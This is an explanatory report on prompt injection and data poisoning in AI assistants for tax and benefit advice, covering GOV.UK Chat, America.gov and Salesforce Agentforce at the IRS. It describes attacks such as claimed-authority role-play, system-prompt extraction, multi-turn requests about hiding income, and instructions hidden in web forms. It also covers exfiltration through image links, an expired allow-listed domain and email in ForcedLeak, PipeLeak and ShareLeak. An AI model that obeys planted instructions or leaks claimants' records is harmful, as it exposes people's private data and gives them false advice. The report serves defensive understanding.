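# Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning in AI Assistants for Tax and Benefit Advice

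## How tax and benefit assistants work and where an attacker can add text

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks that work through the text an AI system takes in. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the organisation running the system or the person using it. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting false or loaded material in the documents the system searches or in the text the model learns from.

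A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes its output one piece at a time, based on the text it is given. An assistant is the whole service a person talks to. It includes the model, a document search, filters, and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's question. It may also have tools for sending a message or opening a record.

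People already ask such services about tax and benefits. In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on subjects including tax, benefits and visas, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the service opened quietly to all users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. More than 7,800 people used it between those dates, and demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The same source cites Ofcom, the communications regulator, which found that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 75% of online adults at least sometimes read the AI summaries above search results. Ofcom's figures cover all subjects,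 and the share that concerns tax or benefits is unknown.

An attack on a tax or benefit assistant can cause data leakage or wrong advice. In data leakage, the assistant reveals information, such as a claimant's address or bank details, to someone with no right to it. Wrong advice includes giving a false deadline, leaving out an entitlement, or linking to a fraudulent site. The assistant can leak only the records it has access to, but any text it reads can lead it to give wrong advice.

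### One question through GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published enough about GOV.UK Chat for an outsider to follow a single question from the phone to the answer. The main source is *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the Government Digital Service. The record describes a four-week pilot with at most 2,000 users, so its figures and model versions apply to that pilot. It gives the example question "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR, or Unique Taxpayer Reference, is the number the tax authority uses to identify a taxpayer's record.

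Chat answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a collection of documents stored as short passages, then gives the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them.

GOV.UK Chat does much of its work before anyone asks a question. When an official with a publishing account publishes or updates a page, the GOV.UK publishing system sends the content to Chat in a message. *Message Queue consumption*, a page of the developers' documentation, describes how Chat processes it. The program checks that the page is of a supported type, is in English and is still in force. If the page fails, the program deletes any passages it holds from that address. If the page passes, the program splits it into passages at its headings and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. *Pilot Technical Architecture*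 (2024) explains that the designers chose this message feed because it brings in changes almost instantly, while the alternative could run days behind. A correction therefore reaches the public almost at once, but so would a false sentence that a page's editors missed.

DSIT reports that GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and that about 100,000 remain after a filter removes content that does not suit a chatbot and entire documents whose type or other labels suggest personal data. Splitting the remaining pages produces roughly 700,000 passages, which take up 36.9 GB. It is a coincidence that the number of passages matches the number of pages on the whole site. Coverage of the May 2026 launch cites 80,000 pages, but the Government Digital Service's announcement uses that figure for the amount of guidance a person would otherwise have to search. For the tool itself, the government's press release,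 *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, gives only "tens of thousands of pages".

A taxpayer types the UTR question into the app. A simple pattern check looks for anything shaped like a phone number, email address or credit card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. DSIT doesn't mention a pattern for UTRs or National Insurance numbers, but its list gives only examples. A guardrail also screens for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce output that its rules forbid. Guardrails check either the question before the model answers or the answer before the user sees it.

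*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the next step, routing, in which a language model sorts the message by intent and picks a response from a fixed set. Greetings and requests for advice are each handled differently, and questions that published guidance can answer, such as the UTR question, go on to the search. The agency maintains that Chat does not attempt to give advice, and it uses the router to separate requests for advice from questions Chat can answer. A taxpayer who follows the steps in an answer will hardly notice the difference between that answer and advice.

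To search, the program turns the question into an embedding with the same model that it used for the passages, and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. It then re-ranks them by document type and similar labels, so that current and relevant guidance ranks higher. The step that matters most for security comes next, when software pastes the content of each search result into the prompt, the text that goes to the language model. The developers' note *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) lists this as the last stage of retrieval. Each passage is in a structured wrapper that includes a description of its page and the headings above it. The prompt also contains the question and the instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that earlier messages serve as context, so the prompt also includes whatever the taxpayer typed before.

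The pilot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running in the government's own account on Amazon's cloud. The model drafts an answer, another model call checks the draft, and the taxpayer sees the answer only if it passes. The answer comes with links to its source pages, which DSIT encourages the user to open as a final check.

GOV.UK Chat cannot look up anyone's Unique Taxpayer Reference (UTR). According to its privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, it cannot access websites outside GOV.UK, other departments' services such as Universal Credit, or the data people enter when they use a government service. The personal data it holds is mostly what users type, which stays on the servers for 12 months. In August 2026, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental and limited to GOV.UK guidance. The agency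 also plans to try out "agentic AI", meaning models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and to extend Chat to new tools and content. Each such extension could widen what an attacker can reach.

### America.gov

The United States opened a comparable service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It draws on roughly 29,000 government websites to answer questions in ordinary language, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. It covers benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and needs no account. It also accepts uploaded documents, a feature that does not appear in the British record. A person who receives a letter from an agency as a PDF can upload it and ask questions about it (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*), so the model processes text that the user did not write.

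Much less is public about the chatbot's design. Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said at the launch that the system was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", the US government, and that changes to agency websites reach it immediately. Retraining a model takes far too long for that, so the system probably runs a search when a user asks a question, as in RAG, though this is an inference. The launch reports give no model version, collection size or order of checks to compare with the British figures. Gebbia named Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok as the models. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that Google confirmed its part, while the White House fact sheet named no supplier.

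According to a notice above the chat, the AI providers do not retain prompts or responses, but the site may keep a response for up to two hours, stored under a hash of the prompt. FedScoop asked the White House how the tools protect personal information and did not immediately get an answer. The New Republic's *Trump Casually Admits His New AI Tool Can Probably Be Hacked* quotes President Trump telling the launch audience that the site "cannot, in theory, be hacked into". Prompt injection does not require breaking into the site, because an attacker's text can arrive in a letter that a user uploads.

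The service should soon handle transactions. Gebbia said users would be able to complete procedures on the site in 2027, although ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) reports that Medicare enrolment and passport renewal will move there later in 2026. The executive order behind the portal exempts tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service.

The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that on launch day the chatbot answered a question about how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and other services under a recent law. It cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to estimate how legislation would change benefits. The article is hostile and infers that officials changed the chatbot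 deliberately. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a similar shift on election questions but does not establish the cause. A new line in the system prompt, a new filter or a different model could produce this effect, and the user would see only the new answer.

### Three kinds of assistant and who writes what they read

GOV.UK Chat and America.gov are public information services without access to personal records. An agency assistant works inside a tax or benefits office and reads case files, which contain application forms, letters, medical evidence and officials' notes. *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)* describes a similar internal tool at HM Treasury, the British finance ministry. Software watches a shared staff folder, copies every change into a searchable store and passes the best matches to a language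 model when somebody asks a question. HERMeS does not index claimants' files, but the same design applied to a case folder would pass a claimant's letter to the model without anyone choosing to send it. *AI Insights*, British government guidance from March 2026, warns that internal systems, as well as public chatbots, are open to attack.

General chatbots search the open web and answer tax questions among many others. More people could write the text they retrieve than with the other kinds of assistant.

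| Who writes | Public information service | Agency assistant with case files | General chatbot with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Questions and earlier messages; on America.gov, uploaded letters too | An official's questions | Questions, pasted text, uploads |
| Claimant or taxpayer | Only as a user | Forms, letters, supporting evidence | Only as a user |
| Official | Published guidance, system prompt | Case notes, internal guidance, system prompt | Government pages, among many others |
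| Website owner | Nothing directly, while the search stays on government sites | Nothing directly, unless the assistant also searches the web | Any page that the search returns |
| Model supplier | The model and its training data | The model and its training data | The model, its training data and usually the system prompt |

The attacks are named after these routes. In direct injection, the person using the chat types the attacker's instructions. This overlaps with jailbreaking, and usage of the terms varies. *AI Insights* describes jailbreaking as the broader effort to defeat a model's safety limits. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a form, document or web page that the assistant reads later, so the attacker may never use the assistant. In retrieval poisoning, someone adds or alters documents so that the search finds them and the model repeats their false content.

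The bottom row is the entry point for training-data poisoning. An attacker plants text in the data a model learns from to change how the model later behaves. Sometimes the change is a backdoor that stays hidden until a chosen word or topic appears. Someone outside the supplier can do this, because training data usually includes a great deal of text from the open web. DSIT does no training of its own for GOV.UK Chat, so it adds no risk at that stage, but it inherits whatever the supplier's data contained.

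The risk of each harm differs across the columns. Wrong advice is the main worry for a public information service, which has little to leak beyond its users' own conversations and uploads. An agency assistant risks both leaks and wrong advice, because a stranger's text and a claimant's record can be in the same prompt. What a general chatbot can leak depends on what the user has pasted in or connected, and any site that ranks well in search can be a source of wrong advice.

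### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a benefits office has a search box for surnames, and its program inserts the typed text directly into a command that fetches the records under that name. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command, and the database may return every record it has. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a marked gap and supplies the typed text separately, so the database engine treats that text as a value, whatever characters it contains.

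A prompt has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or can mark a passage as data, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, and that designers should limit the damage instead.

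In the UTR prompt, the instruction to use only GOV.UK guidance, the passages about registering for tax and the taxpayer's question all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The wrappers around Chat's passages help the model tell the parts apart. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

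How badly models confuse the two is something researchers can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as having one slot for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a small extra request *x*, and put the request in each slot in turn:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

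Here 𝒟 measures how far the two outputs differ and 𝔼 averages over many examples. A score of zero means the model behaves the same wherever the request appears, so it does not separate instructions from data. For real models, the team used a simpler test that looks for telltale words in the output. One task asks whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed that request. Across 9,160 such cases, no model the team tested achieved high separation. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

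Those models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. One of the paper's examples is still directly relevant to tax and benefits because it involves no attacker. A simulated email assistant was meant to summarise messages. One message contained a request to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent it. Letters from tax and benefit offices are full of instructions to the reader, such as to reply by a certain date or send a form, and an assistant that only has to explain such a letter must not carry them out.

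Chat systems label text by role, such as operator, user or outside tool, and a model should give each role its proper authority. In a later paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They found that style influenced the assigned role more than the label did, so the model registers text from a web page as the user's if it sounds like a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

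In one experiment from the same paper, however, plain injected commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they worked 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models memorising familiar attacks, since more inventive attacks still worked. If they are right, resistance to known attacks gives little assurance that a model will resist new ones.

A fix might require changing the model itself. Ordinary models turn instructions and data into numbers in the same way. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers that represent data, so that the model processes the two kinds of text differently from the start. In tests, models with this change separated instructions from data better.

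Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent poisoning. A false passage about how to apply for a UTR does not need to contain any instructions to the model. The model treats the passage as data, as its designers intended, and gives the taxpayer a wrong answer based on it.

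## Instructions typed into the chat

Anyone who can open an assistant can attempt a direct injection by typing a message in the chat box. The attacker doesn't need to plant a document or have access to the agency's computers. The message competes with the instructions the operator wrote beforehand.

The system prompt is the text written by the operator. A guide from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) likens it to a detailed operating manual that sets the chatbot's role, tone, rules and limits. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of how assistants handle questions outside their subject, includes a sample system prompt for a recruitment assistant. It states a primary role and then lists permitted behaviour, such as answering questions about required documents and deadlines. Much of it would suit a benefits office if "job application" were changed to "benefit claim".

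Suppose a benefits assistant has instructions to answer only from official guidance and never to estimate an award. A user types a message telling it to ignore the second rule and name a figure. Software places the message after the system prompt and sends both to the model together. The model will usually refuse because training has made it favour the operator's instructions, but the wording of the message or the conversation before it can outweigh that preference. If the model does give a figure, the software sends that answer back along with the next question, which gives the model a precedent for breaking the rule.

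In a RAG system, the message is also the search query. A message made up mostly of instructions is a poor query, so the search may return passages that have little to do with the benefit the user asked about, leaving the model with less official text to work from. On GOV.UK Chat, both the message and the answer would also have to pass the service's checks.

Banning suspicious phrases is a poor solution because honest users type them too. A taxpayer might write "forget what I said about being employed, I was a contractor" to correct an earlier statement. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same wording can be malicious in one setting and harmless in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's rules allow. Their paper is about indirect injection, but the problem is at least as hard in a chat box, where users are supposed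 to give instructions.

### Claimed authority, prompt extraction and requests in stages

Role-play is among the first things attackers try, according to *AI Insights*. The user describes a scenario or persona in which the usual limits supposedly do not apply. On a tax service, the user might pose as a developer testing it or as a senior official cleared to see internal rules. The model has only the text, so it cannot check the claim. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh the role label, which suggests why a message that sounds official might succeed.

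A false claim of authority works only where the model decides what that authority permits. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of security risks for developers, gives the example of a system prompt stating that administrators have full access to modify user records. An attacker who learns of this line knows which role to claim. The claim doesn't work if ordinary program code checks the person's login before it fetches or changes a record.

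In prompt extraction, the user tries to obtain the system prompt. They may ask for it outright, or ask for a translation or summary so that the request resembles ordinary work. *AI Insights* describes most suppliers' products as quite resilient to this. However, Knostic, a security company, reports using relatively simple means to get what it believes is part of the system prompt of Microsoft's Copilot. Its staff checked the text against the assistant's behaviour. For instance, the text included an instruction to avoid confirming whether Copilot was a "Pro" version, and Copilot did deflect such questions. They allowed that the text might still contain invented passages or be one piece of something longer. Any extracted prompt could be partly or wholly invented, because a model asked for its instructions can write plausible ones.

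A user can also spread a request over several turns. *AI Insights* describes layered instructions that weaken a model's safeguards step by step. On a benefits assistant, somebody who wants help hiding income could ask which kinds of income count, then how the office learns about each kind, then which kinds employers and banks do not report. A claimant might ask the same questions to fill in a form correctly. Chang and colleagues describe a variant, the mosaic prompt, in which the user collects harmless-looking pieces in separate interactions and combines them outside the chat. Checking one message at a time can miss both patterns. Checking the whole conversation would help with the first but not with a mosaic prompt, whose pieces may come from different sessions.

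### What the attacker gets

GOV.UK Chat answers from public guidance and, as DSIT explains, does not make decisions or take actions for users. An attacker who gets past its rules might therefore obtain its hidden instructions, an answer on a forbidden subject, or an embarrassing screenshot. The attacker cannot get another person's tax record by typing alone, because the session has no access to one. The same limit protects Berufsinfomat, the Austrian employment service's careers chatbot, which has no access to customer data, as The Local (2024) reported at its launch.

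There is good evidence that people can jailbreak such services. In November 2024, ahead of a pilot on business and trade questions, DSIT's Government Digital Service acknowledged that it had encountered jailbreaking during internal testing, but gave no examples or success rate. It said that a typical user was highly unlikely to see harmful output, which appears when someone deliberately forces it, and that jailbreaking remained possible even after it had strengthened the guardrails.

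Later tests went better. For the 2025 pilot, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the testers in a routine IT security check both assessed Chat's resistance to jailbreaks. DSIT reports that both found the service resilient overall but would not guarantee that every attempt would fail. Those findings apply to the models and filters in use at the time, and *AI Insights* cautions that safeguards and tests rarely transfer fully from one model version to another.

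The users of an agency assistant are officials, so direct injection is an insider attack. It is dangerous when the assistant can open files that the official is not allowed to see. An official with access to only their own caseload could ask about a neighbour's claim, with only a rule in the system prompt to stop the assistant from answering. OWASP advises enforcing permissions outside the model, in software that gives the same result every time. It also warns against putting passwords or database credentials in the system prompt, because anyone who extracted the prompt would see them.

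A person typing instructions into a general chatbot has less to gain, since the private information they can reach is normally their own. They can gain output that the supplier forbids, such as help with a false claim. America.gov resembles GOV.UK Chat for now, but once it handles transactions, a manipulated session could have consequences beyond a bad answer.

### Who else can be harmed

When a service has no access to records or tools, direct injection generally harms only the person who attempts it, because they receive the bad answer they asked for. This assumes that the person typing wrote the message and that the answer stays in the chat.

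People copy prompts from each other. Somebody could post a long "prompt for getting the most out of your tax return" on a forum, with an instruction buried in it to recommend a particular refund company. Trend Micro, a security company, describes this mechanism in a warning to office workers: attackers conceal commands in harmless-looking text, and the assistant carries them out when a user pastes the text in. To the software it is a direct injection, typed by the user. In practice the user is the victim. (Hidden instructions in files work in a similar way, without the pasting.)

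An attacker can also use a link to share an answer they have manipulated. Some commercial chatbots let users publish a conversation at a web address, and a reader who lands on the last answer may not scroll up to the instructions that produced it. In the 2025 pilot, the public could reach Chat only through the GOV.UK app, which left fewer opportunities for this kind of attack.

A more speculative risk involves America.gov, which stores responses for two hours under a hash of the prompt, presumably to reuse them when someone asks the same thing. If the hash covered only the latest message, an attacker could manipulate the conversation and then ask a common question, and the next person to ask it might receive the distorted answer. Including the earlier messages in the hash would prevent this. Most of the site's design is unpublished, so whether the attack would work is a guess.

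Within a day of America.gov's launch, political commentators and US Senator Adam Schiff were posting screenshots of its answers on social media, as The Poke's *Donald Trump's newly launched chatbot is out there boldly debunking his many lies* (2026) shows. Those seem to have been ordinary answers to ordinary questions. A screenshot of a false benefit deadline could spread in the same way, and people could act on it without ever having opened the chat.

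Anyone with image-editing software can forge a screenshot without using the assistant. Injection also lets them film a real session or give others a prompt that reproduces the result, and both make a denial harder. The Government Digital Service stores conversations for a year, so it could check whether Chat had given a disputed answer. That would be much harder for America.gov, which stores conversations only for a short period.

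Companies have already had trouble of this kind. Deutsche Telekom lists a Chevrolet chatbot that a user manipulated into offering a car for one dollar, and a chatbot at the parcel firm DPD that swore and insulted its own company. It also cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer a refund in 2024 after its chatbot wrongly promised one without being manipulated. The case shows that an organisation may have to honour what its assistant tells a customer, though a person who had coaxed out the promise would presumably have a weaker claim.

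### The America.gov poem

Soon after the launch, people found that typing "play minecraft" into America.gov brought up a long poem. It reworks the text by the Irish writer Julian Gough that players see when they finish the video game Minecraft, replacing the player with a citizen and the game's trials with federal paperwork. When a user then asked about the poem, the chatbot denied writing it, even after the user gave it a PDF of the conversation. Engadget's *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* concluded that the AI was hallucinating, lying or both. An outsider could just as easily have taken the exchange for a successful jailbreak.

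The response was almost certainly a planned joke. Gizmodo asked several people to type the phrase, and all of them got the same text word for word, according to RTVI's Russian-language report *В новом чатботе США нашли пасхалку из Minecraft*. A model composing some 1,800 words afresh each time would vary the wording. But a stored response would also come out identical, so the matching text doesn't prove that the joke was planned.

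The site's code is more conclusive evidence. Anthony David Adams (2026), in *Trump's New Government Chatbot Has a Secret Poem That Says It Loves You*, reports that the outlet RuntimeWire inspected the site and found the whole poem in a file. When a message contains "play minecraft" or "play the block game", the chat software bypasses the model and displays the poem in small chunks, 55 milliseconds apart, as if the model were writing it. Adams is a blogger reporting somebody else's findings, but they fit what Engadget saw elsewhere on the site, where typing "hotdog" turns the search bar into a hot dog and a cheat code from old video games gives the page a 1980s look.

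The phrase triggered ordinary program code and did not override any of the operator's instructions, so the poem is not an example of prompt injection. The code also explains the denial, since the model had not produced the poem. Who put it there is unknown, and the White House had not answered Gizmodo's question about it when RTVI published its report. The episode is a reason to ask, when a government chatbot gives a strange answer, whether other people get the same text and whether the model wrote it. The chatbot's own account of what it did is poor evidence.

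### Should the system prompt be secret?

British government services are supposed to publish their source code. In January 2025 the developers of GOV.UK Chat decided to publish theirs without the prompts, and Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives the reasons. The team had learned from jailbreak testing that the prompts would give a malicious person "a significant advantage". The prompts also contain examples of how the system should not behave, some in inflammatory language, and publishing these could embarrass the agency.

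To keep the material secret, the team had to move it to a separate private store, keep the two parts in sync, and accept that editing and testing the prompts would become harder. The material came to about 80 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 words if it were all plain English. The team also lost part of the project's published history when it rewrote that history to remove old references.

OWASP argues more firmly against relying on secrecy. It says a system prompt should not be treated as a secret or used as a security control, because an attacker can work out many of its rules by sending messages and reading the replies. *AI Insights* takes a middle position, that defences should not rely on secret knowledge but that exposing a system prompt may weaken them.

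The Government Digital Service's testers found that having the prompts helps an attacker, which is compatible with OWASP's view that keeping them secret will not stop one. The agency did not publish how much they help, so outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy delays an attacker by an afternoon or a month. A sensible operator would keep the prompts private to slow attackers down and design everything else as though the text had already leaked.

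The public also has an interest in seeing the instructions. According to Anna Neumann, a researcher at the German research centre RC Trust, users usually learn little about them. America.gov stopped estimating the effects of legislation a day after its launch, and a published system prompt could have shown whether a new instruction was responsible. Publishing the rules on scope and tone but withholding the examples of attacks might serve both the public interest and security, though attackers would still learn something from the published rules.

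Documented cases of system prompt extraction from public-sector chatbots are hard to find. Austria's Berufsinfomat drew heavy criticism when it launched in early 2024, but the two accounts reviewed here concern gender bias and do not mention anyone extracting its system prompt. OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024) records the criticism that the chatbot steered men towards science and women towards the humanities. Thomas Mader of AMS, the employment service, gave a similar account in a June 2026 interview, saying that AMS had built the chatbot to answer primarily from its own sources but stereotypes from the model's general knowledge came through anyway. He also said that AMS had decided from the start not to use AI for legal or benefit information.

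Aviatrix, a security vendor, describes an attack on an AI assistant in government education services. The attacker reportedly disguised a request as structured data, encoded it to get it past the filters, and obtained the assistant's internal instructions. This account is a vendor's summary and needs confirmation. For now, the firmer evidence of extraction comes from commercial products such as Copilot.

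## Instructions hidden in forms and documents, and the leak of personal data

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant or persuades someone else to paste them in. In indirect injection, an outsider writes the instructions into something an organisation will keep, such as a web form, a letter or an email. Days or months later, an official, or a claimant using an assistant at home, asks an ordinary question. The assistant retrieves the stored text to answer it, so the outsider's instructions enter the prompt along with the question and any private records needed for the answer. If the model follows the instructions, it collects some of that private data and puts it where the outsider can get it.

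A model only writes text, so an attacker needs another way to get the data out of the chat. The model can write the data into the web address of a link, which sends it to the attacker if the reader clicks. An image works better for the attacker because nobody has to click. The chat window normally fetches an image as soon as it appears in an answer, and whoever owns the server at that address can read the whole request in a log, including any names or numbers the model added to the end. If the operator has connected tools, the assistant may also be able to send an email or write to another system.

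Greshake and colleagues gave an early description of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested it on several applications, including a mock search engine running GPT-4. In one test, they hid an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It made the model search for a keyword, and that search returned a second instruction. In another test, they encoded the instruction so that a person would see a string of letters and digits, and the attack still worked. They also put an instruction inside an image.

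By November 2026, indirect injection was widely considered the main security threat to AI agents, according to Chang and colleagues. They sort the attacks by nine properties. Some planted instructions take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user asking to pay an invoice, and others are stored in the assistant's memory and take effect in a later session. Another property is whether the system trusts the source of the text. This is awkward for a benefits office, because a form filled in by the public is clearly untrusted, but a case note into which an official has copied the claimant's words probably counts as trusted.

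### ForcedLeak

A flaw called ForcedLeak shows the whole chain working through a web form. Noma Security, an AI security company, found it in July 2025 in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of an organisation's customers and its dealings with them. The fullest account is Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum under the title *ForcedLeak*.

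Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets organizations put a form on their website where visitors can leave contact details and a message. Each submission becomes a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Noma's researchers turned the feature on and looked for a field large enough to hold an attack. The description field accepts 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 English words, while the name, company and email fields accept only 40 or 80 characters each.

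Noma also asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", and Noma concluded that the agent was not restricted to Salesforce topics. Such a restriction might have made the agent only slightly safer, because the part of the attack that stole data was a question about leads, which the agent is meant to answer.

The planted text was written as a short list of questions from a prospective customer. It began with harmless questions, followed by a request for the leads' email addresses and a final request to end the reply with a picture whose web address contained the previous answer.

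In Noma's demonstration, the attack began only when an employee asked the agent to check the lead by name, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The request is believable, but it also instructed the agent to act on whatever the form contained. Noma wrote the request and called it the optimised version. An employee who asked only for a one-line summary might not have triggered the attack. The report gives no attack success rate.

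Getting the picture to load was the hard part because Salesforce's pages had a content security policy, which includes a list of the sites a browser may load images from. A stranger's server would not normally be on that list, but one of the listed domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The domain was still on the list, so the browser's request for the picture went through and sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

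Noma rated the severity 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July. By 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had taken back the expired domain and begun blocking Agentforce from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

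In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the trusted list as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix stopped data from leaving, but Salesforce's wording allows that planted instructions may still work.

Noma demonstrated ForcedLeak but did not report that anyone had used it to steal from a real customer. Noma sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to make them sound serious, but the flaw is not in doubt because Salesforce accepted the finding and changed its product. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, another research group, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had found earlier in Microsoft's Copilot. He added that many other agent platforms were susceptible.

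### Other ways out

Other attackers have not needed the luck of finding an expired domain to buy. In January 2026, *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman. Superhuman's policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so the attacker could create a form there that would store data sent to it in a web address. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the browser contacted Bing, which was on the trusted list, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address with the stolen text in it. That attack began with a link the victim clicked rather than a stored document, but in both products the data got out even though the browser contacted only permitted addresses.

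An agent that can send email can leak data without an image. In April 2026 Capsule Security, a start-up, published two attacks that work through public forms. One, PipeLeak, again targeted Agentforce. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that the attacker puts instructions in a lead form, and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then looks up customer records and emails them out. Capsule showed it taking records in bulk. The trusted list that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak covers web addresses, so it doesn't apply to data sent by email.

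The other attack, ShareLeak, worked on agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker planted text in a comment field on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. According to the VentureBeat article *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), the text imitated a system message, and Copilot Studio joined it directly to the agent's real instructions. The agent then collected customer data and emailed it out through Outlook. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the email. A separate check for sensitive data leaving the organisation was not triggered, because the agent had permission to send mail through Outlook. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a Croatian security record, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needed no login.

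According to the text of the VentureBeat article, data leaked during Capsule's tests even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms had raised a flag. The headline suggests that data kept leaking after Microsoft's patch of 15 January 2026, but the text does not support this. Capsule had found the flaw on 24 November 2025, about seven weeks before the patch.

Salesforce's response to PipeLeak is less clear. The same article reports Capsule's view that the email route remained open, while TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Salesforce addressed the issue. A later statement may account for the difference. Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying VentureBeat, quotes Salesforce as having "remediated the specific scenario described" and reports that the company made human confirmation the default for email actions. Salesforce had earlier called the email route "configuration-specific" and pointed out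 that customers could turn on this confirmation step. Capsule objected that approving each action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. The objection has some force for a sales team handling thousands of enquiries, but much less for a tax office, where a human check before an agent emails a taxpayer's details to an outside address seems a small burden.

Attacks can also spread by email. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises a report by the non-profit Center for Internet Security that includes a research demonstration called Morris II. A malicious email entered the document collection of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote new emails containing sensitive information and the same malicious instructions, which other assistants could then read.

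### Agentforce at the US tax agency

In November 2025, two months after Noma's disclosure, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was rolling out Agentforce, its first use of AI agents, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agents were to work in the Office of Chief Counsel, which employs the agency's lawyers, in the Office of Appeals, and in the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people having difficulty with the IRS. Their tasks include summarising and searching cases.

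Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, told Axios that the IRS's AI agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money, and that Salesforce does not advocate processing tax returns without human review. Those limits guard against wrong decisions and fraudulent payments, but an agent that only reads and summarises can still leak what it reads if it can include images in its answers or send messages. Axios does not report whether the IRS's agents can do either.

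Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak before the announcement, and there is no evidence that ForcedLeak or PipeLeak affected the IRS. ForcedLeak depended on Web-to-Lead, a tool for collecting sales prospects that a tax agency has little obvious reason to use.

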